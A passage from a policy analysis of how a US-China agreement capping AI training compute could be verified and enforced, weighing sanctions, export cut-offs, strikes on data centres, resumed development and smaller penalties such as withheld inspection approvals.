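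An inspector could certify that a company had registered its projects and admitted auditors, but not that nobody in the country had done restricted research. Similarly, German arms designers kept working on tanks in the 1920s while inspectors counted the country's rifles. A country that had secretly improved its methods would also gain more from each increase in the cap. If its methods needed a third of the usual compute, a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would let it achieve what its rival would need 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to achieve. The code for the first large runs after an increase would therefore deserve especially close inspection.

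### Enforcement between the United States and China

Scher and colleagues propose responding to a violation first with diplomacy and economic sanctions, then, if necessary, with other action to disrupt the offending project. A coalition led by the United States and China could probably use these measures against most countries, but it is much less clear what would happen if one of the two leaders cheated. Under the article that sets up the draft's Executive Council, the Council approves short-notice inspections and makes its decisions by consensus. Read by itself, that article would let either government block an inspection of its own territory.

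Sanctions would take far longer to hurt than the 29 days in the missing-chips example. The Security Council could not impose them, because both countries have a veto, so each would have to act with whatever allies it could persuade. Both would lose trade, and China has already threatened countermeasures over the American chip rules of November 2026. A government might still accept those losses to punish a proven violation.

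An export cut-off is a more credible threat because Washington already restricts chip sales to China. But those restrictions also leave Washington with few sales to cut off. It would first have to allow more sales as part of the agreement, and if it later stopped them, China would keep the chips already delivered. China could respond by halting exports of minerals that chipmakers need. A cut-off might hold back a country's AI industry over several years, but it would not stop a training run already under way.

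A threat to attack data centres is barely credible between two nuclear powers. The United States and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. An attack on China or the United States could start a nuclear war, perhaps over a mistake in the chip records. It would also end inspections, as bombing did in Iraq and Iran, and it would not destroy copies of a model already stored elsewhere. Cyberattacks or sabotage would be less dangerous and therefore more likely, but they would work poorly as a formal penalty because the attacker would probably deny responsibility and the victim would trust inspectors even less.

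Either country could instead respond by resuming its own development, which is the penalty in Gan's model. It could do this without anyone's permission, as fast as it can restart its chips. But a government that believed a race would probably end in catastrophe might prefer to stay paused, and its rival could count on that. This problem appears in Gan's model when he replaces his milder figures with the AI Futures Project's, which imply an 80% chance of catastrophe in a race. The threat to restart is then not credible for the first six months, until safety research has made a race less dangerous. At the original cost of monitoring, the pause can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

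Threats of smaller penalties are more credible. Under the institute's draft, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve each medium-sized training run, so either government could respond to a late declaration or a refused inspection by withholding its next approval. It could also refuse the next increase in the cap. Neither step risks a war, and the government could reverse both once the other side complied. These penalties would be useful against obstruction and minor cheating, but a country that had secretly trained a far more capable model would have little reason to care about its next approval.
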